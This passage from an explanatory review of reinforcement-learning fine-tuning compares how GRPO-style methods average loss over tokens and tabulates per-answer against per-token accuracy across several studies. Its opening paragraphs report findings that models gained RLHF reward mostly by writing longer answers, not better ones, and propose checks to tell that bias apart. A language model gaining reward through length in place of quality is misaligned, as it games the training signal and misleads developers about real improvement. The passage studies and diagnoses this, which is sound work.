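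Length bias can also come from the reward. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, which found that much of the gain in reward during RLHF came from longer answers rather than better ones. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that reward models and preference datasets often favour longer answers.

That is a reward error if the deployer doesn't share the preference, and replacing GRPO's divisor with a constant would not correct it.

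The two faults should also have different effects. A reward model biased toward length encourages longer answers whether they are right or wrong, and it will score the longer of two finished answers higher even if no training takes place. GRPO's divisor affects only training, where it favours short right answers and long wrong ones. A developer can therefore test the reward model on pairs of equally good answers that differ in length, then compare how the lengths of right and wrong answers change during training. The second check needs care because hard problems may produce long wrong answers under any divisor.

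### Whether the choice still matters after tuning

All three divisors were in use in 2026. According to Huang and colleagues, verl, a widely used open-source training program, averages over all tokens by default. Chaybouti and colleagues divide by a constant. *ACLArena* (2026) and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) both train agents with GSPO, which keeps the division by length, and choose it for stability.

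Practical advice also conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer but not more accurate. *EviRover* recommends averaging within each attempt when training agents.

Several studies have compared averaging within each answer with averaging over all tokens. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) did so for mathematical reasoning, and *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) for agents that act over many turns. The table gives average accuracy, or the success rate in the last two rows:

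| Experiment | Averaged within each answer | Averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| Same, 3 billion | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Same, 7 billion | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO problems | 34.5 | 33.6 |
| Same, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.8 | 43.6 |
| Same, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris problems | 31.7 | 32.9 |
| Same, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1 | 43.5 |
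| *Token-Level Policy Optimization* | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, 1.7 billion | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| Same, 4 billion | 24.4 | 21.5 |

In mathematics, the two methods mostly differ by about a point or less, and neither is consistently better. The three near-ties from Wang and colleagues came from training with answers capped at 2,048 tokens, so lengths could vary less.

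The starting model may also determine which average works better. *Part I* (2025), which compared common training techniques, found that averaging over all tokens worked better for an 8-billion-parameter base model, while averaging within each answer worked better for a version already trained to follow instructions. That agrees with the instability Nohara and colleagues saw in a base model whose answers varied widely in length.

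The last two rows of the table show each method at the better of two learning rates, so they come closest to a comparison after tuning. Averaging within each attempt was still ahead by 3 to 4 points, so for agents the choice of averaging method can matter even after some tuning. Comparing methods at a single learning rate can be misleading. At the lower rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher with averaging over all tokens (21.1% against 20.2%), but at the higher rate it scored 2.8 points higher with averaging within each attempt.
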